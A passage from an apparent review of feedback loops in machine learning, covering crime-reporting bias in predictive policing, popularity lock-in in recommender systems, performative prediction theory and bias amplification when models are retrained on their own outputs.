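The survey figures show how this can happen. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the six months covered, and 13% of those victims reported it, which gives about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, which gives about 3.6. Usaquén therefore looks safer in the police data, even though a larger share of its residents were victims.

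This weakens the repair for the urn model, because the repair doesn't adjust reports and so reaches the true split only if reports follow the true crime rates. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but victims report 13% of it in one and 28% in the other. A department that relies entirely on reports would send the first district 32% of its patrols instead of 50%. More years of data would not correct this error, though it would not grow either.

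Reports may also depend on patrols. Jabri suggests that residents may be more likely to report gunshots when police are nearby, although some of the extra calls may have come from officers. If residents do respond that way, part of the feedback runs through the reports, which the repair does not adjust.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for uneven reporting by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the predicted hot spots were often in the wrong squares within the district. At a reporting rate of 13%, a square with five crimes has about an even chance of producing no reports, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would mean separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas.

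*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses only crime records to match areas with similar ones and look for inconsistencies. This method can suggest where to investigate, but it can't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### Newer evidence and present use

Research from 2026 has improved the simulations more than the field evidence. Semsar and colleagues ran simulations of Baltimore that started from real crime records. In some of them, the feedback sent a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland pattern. The direction of the skew therefore seems to depend on the city and its records, so a finding from one city can't be assumed to hold in another.

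Police still use place-based prediction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example. According to Butt (2026), Canadian police services continue to deploy predictive tools without formal, government-led audits of their effects on racial bias. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker suggested AI-driven predictive policing could become an integral part of police software.

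The runaway loop in policing is thus a proven mechanism, but researchers have observed only parts of it. They have found skewed forecasts from dozens of departments, and in one city patrols appear to have raised some kinds of records and lowered others. No study seems to have followed a real department long enough to show its patrols becoming more and more concentrated because of the records they generated. Such a study would need several years of patrol logs and a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police, and most departments have been unwilling to release even the logs.

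## When do recommender systems make popular items more popular?

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products a website shows each user, and in what order. They are easier to study than police patrols, because the companies that run them can log every click and test different versions on millions of people. They can also form a similar loop, in which past clicks determine the ranking, the ranking determines how many people notice each item, and the new clicks go to the items people notice.

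The loop relies on position bias, which is people's tendency to choose whatever is near the top of a list.

### How a lead locks in

In an invented example, a site offers two equally good items and puts the one with more clicks on top, tossing a coin if they are tied. The top position gets 70% of the clicks, so each click widens the leader's lead by one with probability 0.7 and narrows it by one with probability 0.3.

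Let *q* be the chance that a lead of one click ever disappears. The next click goes to the rival with probability 0.3, which erases the lead, or to the leader with probability 0.7, which extends the lead to two. A lead of two disappears only if it shrinks by one twice, which has probability *q*², so *q* = 0.3 + 0.7*q*². The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and 3/7 applies here because the lead grows on average. By the same reasoning, the chance that the rival ever closes a lead of *k* clicks is (3/7)^*k*. That is 43% for a lead of one click, 1.4% for a lead of five and 0.02% for a lead of ten.

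Since the items are equally good, luck in the first few clicks decides which one leads permanently. Even with this random lock-in, the leader's share settles at 70%, because the lower place still draws 30% of the clicks. In a catalogue of thousands, where few people scroll past the first screen, the items at the bottom would get almost no clicks.

Luck can also keep a worse item on top. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of choice in which quality, popularity and position each multiply the odds that a user picks an item. Suppose users would choose item A over item B 60% of the time if position didn't matter, and the top place multiplies an item's odds by 7/3, as before. A then gets 78% of the clicks from the top place and 39% from the lower one. If B gets five clicks ahead, A has only an 11% chance of ever catching up. When both start with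 zero clicks, B ends up permanently on top in about 26% of runs.

If users would choose A at least 70% of the time, though, A always catches up eventually. So a worse item can stay on top permanently only if the advantage of being ranked first is larger than the difference in quality.

### What happens in simulations

Real recommenders tailor their lists to each user, which makes the arithmetic much harder, so researchers simulate them. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. They tried three algorithms:

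- MostPopular recommends the most popular films that the user hasn't seen.
- UserKNN finds the 50 users with the most similar ratings and recommends what they liked.
- BPR describes every user and film with 50 learned numbers and recommends the films that fit the user best.

Each simulation ran for 20 rounds. In each round, the algorithm learned from 80% of the ratings and gave every user a list of recommendations. The simulated user picked an item from the list, strongly favoring those near the top, and the program added it to the user's profile with an estimated rating. The next round started from the enlarged profiles.

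With all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, while the share of the catalogue that appeared on anyone's list fell. BPR's recommendations shifted towards popular films fastest.

The loop affected women more than men. Women made up 28% of the users and had given a quarter of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues compared the mix of genres in each user's profile with the mix at the start, and found that women's profiles changed more than men's under every algorithm. Women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users, which men's ratings dominated. The simulation changed the system's record of users' tastes but not the tastes themselves, and a recommender has only that record to work from.

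Old data slow this loop down, as they do in the urn model of policing. If the recommended films are more popular than those already in the data by a gap θ, adding *K* new ratings to *D* old ones raises the average popularity by *K*θ/(*D* + *K*). With one new film per user per round, the average rises by about 0.6% of the gap each round. Mansoury and colleagues present this formula as a proof of amplification, but the simulation is better evidence, because the formula assumes that the gap is positive, which is what needs explaining.

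People's choices growing alike may not matter if they end up with things they like more. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) tested this by simulating 100 users, each with a known true liking for every item. At each step, every user chose one item based on how attractive it looked and how high it ranked. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as attractive as the top one to be chosen. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with a random list and an ideal list sorted by true liking. For pairs of similar users, it measured overlap as the number of items both had taken divided by the number at least one had taken.

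When a recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level of overlap under the ideal list. With retraining at every step, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and the excess kept growing. Users didn't get more useful items as a result, and those who got the least useful items tended to be the ones whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Most of the harm seems to come from the retraining, because the same algorithms were fairly harmless when trained only once.

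The simulation may exaggerate the result because it was set up so that users could already see, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender can add little to what such users know, but it can still mislead them by ranking a good item low.

### Eight versions of the same music market

In a simulation, users follow whatever rule the researchers wrote. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) instead studied real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 visitors, most of them teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download them for free.

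A fifth of the visitors saw no information about other people's choices, and their downloads served as the measure of a song's quality. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. In experiment 1, these visitors saw the songs in a random order with the download counts beside them. In experiment 2, which repeated the setup, the site sorted the songs by downloads.

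In both experiments, downloads were more unequally distributed in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the inequality was greater with the sorted list. The hits also varied from world to world. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and the difference between worlds was also larger with the sorted list.

Quality still had a directional effect at the extremes, where the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The songs in between could end up almost anywhere, which is closer to random lock-in. Inequality also levelled off before the experiments ended, so these markets amplified early differences without a single song taking over.

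Sorting the songs made the counts more noticeable and also moved the popular songs to the top, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of other people's opinions. Position probably mattered a good deal, because at least half of the visitors listened to no more than one song. The two experiments also drew different groups (36% female in one and 74% in the other), although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much.

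If early popularity is partly luck, false popularity should also make songs more popular. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment of this kind, in which researchers showed 12,207 participants the reverse of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Field experiments point both ways

A recommender is not always wrong to favour popular items, since many are popular because they are good. Tennenholtz and colleagues add that people may get more out of a film or song if their friends know it too, in which case popularity is part of what they want.

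The simulations also assume that people accept what they are shown. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, users choose by rank alone, and in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, they have to choose an item at every step. Real users can search for something else or close the app. Field experiments avoid this assumption, but their results look contradictory at first.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment at a large North American retailer with 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. Some customers saw "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations and others saw none. The recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products, and purchase-based recommendations did so more than those based on page views. Individual customers sometimes bought a wider range of products than before, but similar customers discovered the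 same ones. Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but they lost market share because sales of popular products rose even more.

Spotify's experiment gave the opposite result for overall diversity. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report on about 850,000 Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, some users saw podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Users who got personal recommendations streamed 28.9% more podcasts. Individual listeners streamed a narrower mix of categories, but they differed more from one another, so podcast listening as a whole became more diverse.

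The baselines explain much of the disagreement. The retailer compared recommendations with none at all, while Spotify compared them with a bestseller list, which is already so concentrated that it is hard to exceed. An experiment at Wayfair, a furniture retailer, which *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes, fits this pattern. Its control group also got popularity-based recommendations, and personalised ones again made overall sales more diverse.

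Spotify's experiment is also limited as a test of feedback because the company computed both sets of recommendations in advance and never updated them. Listeners' responses therefore could not change later recommendations and make an initial deviation grow.

A newer experiment at Netflix suggests the amplification depends on how good the recommender is. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other got every improvement Netflix released during those 60 days. The improvements cut concentration, measured as the sum of the squared market shares of all titles, by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Plays moved from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the bottom half hardly gained. Viewing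 hours rose by 0.37%.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to tell whether a user would like something else. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it does this less often. Its choices then depend less on total clicks, which lowers the loop's gain. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which also uses Netflix data, estimates that switching to a popularity-based recommender would reduce engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse.

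All of Aridor's team worked at Netflix. Their experiment compared a newer recommender with an older one, so it didn't measure whether viewing is more concentrated than it would be without recommendations. Personalised systems can still favour popular items. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examined a music recommender from the streaming service Deezer. Songs that were common in the training data made up an even larger share of the recommendations, while many rare songs were never recommended. If listeners accepted those recommendations and the system learned from the result, the next set of training data would be more skewed.

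### Recommenders built on language models

The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* finds that off-the-shelf LLMs often favour popular items less than older recommenders do, but can also amplify popularity bias. Two simulations from 2026 modelled repeated rounds of recommendation.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three ways of using LLMs in recommenders, running each system for five periods on data about films, books and local businesses. In the first, GPT-4o made up extra interactions between users and little-known items, and in the second, it wrote profiles of users and items. From the start, both systems recommended items that were more popular than users' real choices. In the third, a much smaller model, OPT-6.7B, picked items directly. Its recommendations started out about as popular as users' real choices or slightly less so, but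 between 4% and 13% of the items it recommended didn't exist, which may have made its recommendations look more varied. The popularity of its recommendations then kept rising over the five periods.

By default, this simulation treats every recommended item as consumed. When Park and colleagues replaced half of these items with ones the users had actually chosen, the bias was generally weaker, so assuming that users accept every recommendation accounts for some of the effect. They also measured attention, the weight that a language model gives to each part of its prompt. The system that picked items directly had the user's history in its prompt. For 86–92% of users, the history entry with the most weight was one of the system's earlier recommendations. With half the items replaced, this fell to 45–65%.

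In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to play the customers. Up to 20,000 simulated shoppers each chose one product per round for 15 rounds, and the recommenders retrained after every round. Two of the recommenders were generative, meaning they write out a product's code piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence. These caused less narrowing in what shoppers saw than two conventional recommenders did, and larger versions kept more variety. Codes based on which products the same people bought led to more narrowing than codes based on what the products were.

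These two simulations are not enough to conclude that LLMs make the loop better or worse in general. The results depend on what the model does in the system and on how readily the users accept its suggestions.

### Random exposure and position correction

One remedy is to show some items at random, so that those with few clicks can collect more. In the two-item example, suppose 20% of visitors see the items in random order. The leader's share of the clicks falls from 70% to 66%, and the chance that the rival ever catches up from five clicks behind rises from 1.4% to 3.6%. That chance is still very low because the ranking still counts the clicks that items got from being in the top place.

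Random exposure works much better if the site ranks the items only by clicks from visitors who saw the random order, because position then favours neither item. If users prefer A 60% of the time, A gets about 58% of those clicks, and it takes about 140 of them to put A's share two standard errors above an even split. If a fifth of visitors see the random order, the site needs about 700 clicks in total.

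Recommending items at random does little harm when there are only two, but in a large catalogue most items suit any given user badly. In *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems*, Chong and Abeliuk (2020) ran several recommendation methods on real ratings of 100 jokes. Recommending by popularity and retraining on the results gave the most unequal exposure. Random recommendation gave the jokes nearly equal exposure, but with a high risk of showing people jokes they didn't like.

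A site can reduce this loss by favouring items it is still unsure about and stopping once it has enough data. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that a recommender which naively ranks by popularity can keep losing a fixed average amount of user benefit per visit for as long as it runs. Their alternative algorithm treats little-known items optimistically, and its average loss per visit shrinks towards zero if the lists vary enough.

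Exploration can also have unintended effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to encourage users to sleep by boosting videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users liked them. The campaign provided that data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity videos. In Spotify's experiment, where the recommendations didn't learn from users' responses, the effects faded soon after it ended.

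**Correcting for position** leaves the list as it is and changes how the site counts clicks, much like dividing crime records by the probability of a patrol. Suppose B is on top although users prefer A 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 clicks, B gets about 609 and A gets 391. If the items were equally good, the top place would draw 70% of clicks and the second place 30%. Dividing by these shares gives 609/0.7 = 870 for B and 391/0.3 = 1,303 for A, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in A's favour, which matches users' preferences. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, weighting the data made users' choices both less alike and more useful.

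The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the position effect. In the example of two equally good items, the top one gets 700 clicks and the other gets 300, so the top place draws 70% of clicks. With an estimate of 60%, the corrected counts are 1,167 and 750, and the leader keeps an undeserved advantage. With an estimate of 80%, they are 875 and 1,500, and the correction penalises whichever item is on top. The most direct way to measure the effect is to shuffle the list for some users, so the correction usually needs a little random exposure. As with rarely patrolled districts, estimates of quality are noisy for items that few people see, and there are none for items that nobody sees.

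Randomizing the order of items does not stop popular items from becoming more popular when people follow the crowd. In experiment 1 of the music study, every visitor saw the songs in a random order, so position favoured no song, but the visible download counts still made the market more unequal. A site could hide the counts, but some users want them. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that if the site keeps them, clicks may not contain enough information to separate an item's quality from its popularity, however many clicks the site collects.

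## When does retraining settle, and when does it amplify bias?

In Chaney and colleagues' simulations, most of the harm came from retraining recommenders on choices the recommenders had influenced. Yet companies normally retrain a model when its predictions stop matching new data. This works if the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will cause another, and the process may never end.

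Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining settles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw treatment, which makes death more likely. This forecast is self-fulfilling and creates a reinforcing loop. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well, so the forecast is self-negating and creates a balancing loop.

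### Stable and optimal models

Standard machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, *D*(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The map gives the distribution of data that appears once people act on the model's predictions. For a lender, *D*(θ) covers who applies and who repays under a given set of credit scores.

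A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E over *z* ~ *D*(θ) of ℓ(*z*; θ),

where *z* is one case and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about it. θ appears twice, because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the data.

Retraining deals with only one of these effects. It takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and finds the model that would have fitted them best:

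θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E over *z* ~ *D*(θₜ) of ℓ(*z*; θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*X*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ sets how much the probability would vary with *X* without the prediction's influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome.

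The coin can stand for two groups of borrowers, A (*X* = +1) and B (*X* = −1), with heads meaning default. A high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which causes more defaults. The best fit to the current data is always μ + εθₜ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining from θ₀ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4.

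| Model θ | Predicted defaults, A and B | Actual defaults, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% |
| 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 76.3% and 23.8% |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% |

The gain of this loop is ε = 0.25, so each retraining leaves the model a quarter as far from the stable model as it was before. The loop settles quickly, but it also multiplies the original gap between the groups by 1/(1 − 0.25), widening it from 40 percentage points to 53.

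The stable model would match the lender's repayment records perfectly. It predicts that 76.7% of group A will default, and 76.7% do. But about seven of those percentage points exist only because the model's own predictions led to high interest rates. More data of the same kind would further confirm the model. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers.

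To find the skew, the lender would need to learn what happens under another model, for instance by offering the standard rate to a random sample of applicants. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A model's own data are enough to certify that it is stable, but certifying that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data those models would produce.

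The optimal model doesn't help group A either. It predicts 90% defaults where 80% occur and widens the gap to 60 points. Its performative risk is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179) because pushing outcomes towards the extremes makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The definitions of stability and optimality include no requirement about groups, so a developer who cares about the gap has to add one.

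Under the same equations, a self-negating prediction narrows the gap. Suppose the lender treats a high predicted risk as a reason to offer help, so that ε is −0.25. With retraining, the predicted risk moves from 0.2 to 0.15 to 0.1625 and settles at 0.16. The gap in default rates falls from 40 percentage points to 32.

In both versions, the loop only changes the size of an existing difference. If μ is zero, the groups start equal and stay equal.

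### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how strongly the model affects the data. If two models' parameters differ by a distance *d*, the data distributions they produce may differ by at most ε*d*. The theorem measures that difference as the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if moving piles of earth.
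- **Smoothness (β)** limits how abruptly the loss responds. When a data point moves by some distance, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters may change by at most β times that distance. The original version places the same limit on changes in the parameters.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** requires the loss to curve upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. There is then one clear best model for any data, and a small change in the data cannot move it far.

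The condition is that εβ/γ is below 1. Moving the model by *d* changes the data by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss at the old best model by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the new best model is at most βε*d*/γ away from the old one. So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the gain, and after *k* rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 if we count only changes in the outcome, which is the only part of the data that the predictions affect. The limit is therefore 0.25, the same as the actual gain.

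The theorem also bounds the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss changes by at most *L* times any change in the data, that distance is at most 2*L*ε/γ. A stable model is therefore close to optimal when predictions have weak effects, but it may not be when the effects are strong.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining can go on forever. One example is the loss β*y*θ, which is linear in θ, with θ limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the outcome *y* equals εθ, retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so it alternates between the two however weak the effect is. Perdomo and colleagues construct similar failures for a loss that isn't smooth and for effects with ε at or above γ/β. These are worst cases, so a loop with ε above γ/β may still settle in practice.

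One remedy is to penalize large parameters, which raises γ. In the coin example, a penalty of 0.25θ² lowers the gain to 0.2 and moves the stable model to 0.2. The gap in default rates is then 50 points instead of 53, but the model predicts a 70% default rate for a group in which 75% default.

### Strong effects and thresholds

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the theorem's restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". The main objection is that decisions based on thresholds can violate them. If a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk, outcomes jump at that risk. A tiny change in the model can then have a large effect on the data, and no finite ε bounds the effect relative to the size of the change.

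A decision threshold can leave retraining with no stable model to settle on, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose a school predicts each student's risk of dropping out and helps everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. The help always works, and everyone else drops out. If the model predicts 0% for all students, nobody gets help and all of them drop out. The retrained model then predicts 100%, so everyone gets help and nobody drops out. The next model goes back to 0%, and the cycle repeats.

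Even where stable models exist, finding one may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the task, which is easy when εβ/γ is below 1, can be as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Computer scientists don't expect a fast method for finding such equilibria.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by having the developer keep several models and draw one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data. Such a mixture always exists, however the predictions affect the outcomes. Their algorithm finds one after a number of deployments roughly proportional to *d*·log(1/*a*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *a* is the permitted error. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable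 model. The algorithm requires a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have.

The school example shows that a stable model can still leave many students without help. If the school predicts 49% for a random half of its students and 50% for the rest, only those at 50% get help, and the other half drop out. The predictions look accurate, and the mixture is stable to within 0.005 in squared error. If the school predicted 50% for everyone, all students would get help, none would drop out, and the squared error would be slightly lower. But that model isn't stable, because retraining on a year without dropouts would bring the prediction back to 0%.

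### When badly served users leave

The coin loop needs an initial difference to amplify. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) found a loop that can make a fair model unfair even when the groups start out equal. This loop depends on which users keep using the model, as when non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser.

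Training normally minimises the average loss, so a small group counts for little. In their model, the number of users from a group in the next round is

(current users) × (share who stay) + (new arrivals),

and the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. The developer then retrains on whoever is left.

In their simplest example, users in one group have the value −1 and users in the other have +1. The model is a single number θ, its loss for each user is the squared distance to that user's value, and the share of users who stay is *e*^(−loss). When the groups are the same size, the best θ is 0. Both groups then have a loss of 1, and about 37% of each group stays.

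If by chance the +1 group is larger than its usual size by a small fraction *d* and the other group is smaller by the same fraction, the best θ moves to *d*. The +1 group's loss falls to about 1 − 2*d*, and its retention rises by a factor of about 1 + 2*d*. Together, the extra users and the extra retention give it a lead of about 3*d*/*e* in the next round. The gain is 3/*e*, or 1.10, so the lead doubles about every seven rounds. Retraining causes this runaway loop, because if θ had stayed at 0, the gain would have been 1/*e*, or 0.37, and the lead would have died out. The only other resting points are −1 and +1, where the model serves one group perfectly and the other group's share of the users approaches zero.

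With equal groups at the start, this is random lock-in. In practice one group is usually smaller, and the loop then has a direction.

Bias does not necessarily grow when users leave more readily. If retention were *e* to the power of minus twice the loss, the gain would be 5/*e*², or about 0.68, and the equal split would be stable. Each round, 86% of users would then leave, and new arrivals, half from each group, would replace them before an imbalance could build up.

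Some models have no such safe range. If the loss is the absolute distance rather than the squared distance, the best θ is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group is even slightly larger. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention rule can make the equal split stable in this case.

They also simulated a classifier that started with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. As a remedy, they tested distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst plausible reweighting of the data. In effect, training ignores cases with a loss below a threshold and gives extra weight to cases far above it. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation, the method kept the disadvantaged group's accuracy at about 80%.

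Hashimoto and colleagues ran a less direct test with real people. They trained autocomplete systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They then asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets with one of the systems and say whether they would keep using it, and used the answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds. The robust method raised the median satisfaction of people retyping African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention from 70% to 85%, but left the other group slightly worse off. The workers were assigned a dialect they didn't necessarily speak, however, and nobody actually left a service.

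The method can also treat noise as a minority group, because mislabelled or malicious data have high losses too. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves advise against relying on it for loans or criminal justice, where the people with high losses may not be the groups that need protection.

### Nurses, doctors and the likeliest label

A model can also change its training data without changing anyone's behaviour. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto consider an image-tagging program whose users post the tagged photos online. The developer trains the next version on photos collected from the internet, including some with labels from the previous version.

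Suppose the training data contain photos of women in hospital clothing, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who look the same in the photos. A program that minimises its errors labels every one of them "nurse", because that is right two times out of three. If the program labels 80% of the new photos and people label the rest correctly, 93% of the new labels are "nurse". If the program and people each label half, 83% are. The next version again labels all of these women "nurse".

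A program that samples would instead label a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor". It makes more mistakes, since it is right only five times out of nine, but the proportion of nurses stays at two thirds on average. If people added no labels, the sampling program would behave like the policing urn with equal crime rates, which has a gain of 1, but any steady supply of correct labels brings the gain below 1.

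Sampling at a low temperature falls between these two extremes. The following calculation is not from Taori and Hashimoto. Suppose the true split is even and a program samples its labels at temperature *T*. Near an even split, the program multiplies any deviation in its training data by 1/*T*. If people supply a share *h* of each new dataset and the developer discards the old data, each round of retraining multiplies the deviation by (1 − *h*)/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, people have to supply more than half of the labels to keep the even split stable. If they supply only 20%, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.6 per round at first, and the data settle at about 89% for whichever label got ahead.

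Taori and Hashimoto's own result covers many kinds of bias. Let δ be the most by which a model's outputs can be more biased than its training data, which they call its calibration error. In each round, people add *m* new examples and the model adds *k*. The model's total bias amplification then never exceeds

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

This is the formula for a recurring push in a loop with a gain below 1. The model adds at most δ in each round, and a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of its bias returns in the next dataset. Dividing δ by 1 minus that share gives the bound. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new data, 5δ if it supplies 80%, and 100δ if it supplies 99%. Without human data, there is no limit.

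This kind of guarantee is useful only when δ is small. For the program that always picks "nurse", δ is at least 33 percentage points, and five times that is at least 165, which is above the maximum possible value of 100.

### Three experiments with data feedback

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on images of animals and objects, half of which were dogs. They began with 50,000 images, added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds, and retrained a classifier from scratch each time. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew.

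This stability is surprising because the classifier always picked the most likely label. Their explanation is that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly tends to reproduce the mix of labels among cases it can't distinguish, so it behaves like a sampler even though it has no explicit randomness. The growing dataset also helped limit the bias, which grew more and came closer to the bound when they held the amount of training data constant.

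Gender labels were much less stable. The task was to label activities in photos and the people doing them. For activities in which women made up 60–80% of the people shown, the average share was about 70%, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities that mostly showed men, the predictions shifted towards men. Most of the distortion came from ordinary training, since 20 of the 27 points of increase in the 97% case were there before any feedback.

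The text experiment compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2, a small early language model. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, which here made up 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the continuation that is most probable as a whole. The model wrote 80% of the new text for 13 rounds.

With sampling, the average number of quotation marks per text, a rough sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the bound. The bound uses an estimate of δ from the first model, and that estimate can be too low. The share of toxic texts stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, although 23% of the original texts were toxic. So the loop can also amplify a deviation that most people would welcome.

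If fitting the data closely makes a model behave like a sampler, overfitting might stabilise beam search. When Taori and Hashimoto trained the model five times as long, the quotation marks ended at 0.8 instead of 5.7. But the longer training also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, from 32 to 599.

### Language models trained on synthetic text

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) reported that training on the outputs of earlier models can reduce both performance and fairness over generations. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked this process in a language model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models most people use.

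Researchers trained a language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread equally over 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself. In some runs, the model continued the opening of a human biography. In others, it wrote a new one after seeing three human examples. For each setup, the researchers either kept training the same model or restarted from the original one every round.

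To measure bias, the researchers gave the model biographies it hadn't seen and asked it to choose between two professions for each. They compared its accuracy for men and for women in each of the 28 professions, then used the root mean square to combine the differences into one typical gap. After the model was trained on human text, this gap was 13.2 percentage points.

| Training text in later rounds | Highest gap | Final gap | Final accuracy |
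|---|---|---|---|
| The same human biographies | 13.2 | 12.6 | 74% |
| Continuations, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 77% |
| Continuations, restarted model | 18.3 | 17.9 | 78% |
| New biographies, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 72% |
| New biographies, restarted model | 19.7 | 18.9 | 82% |

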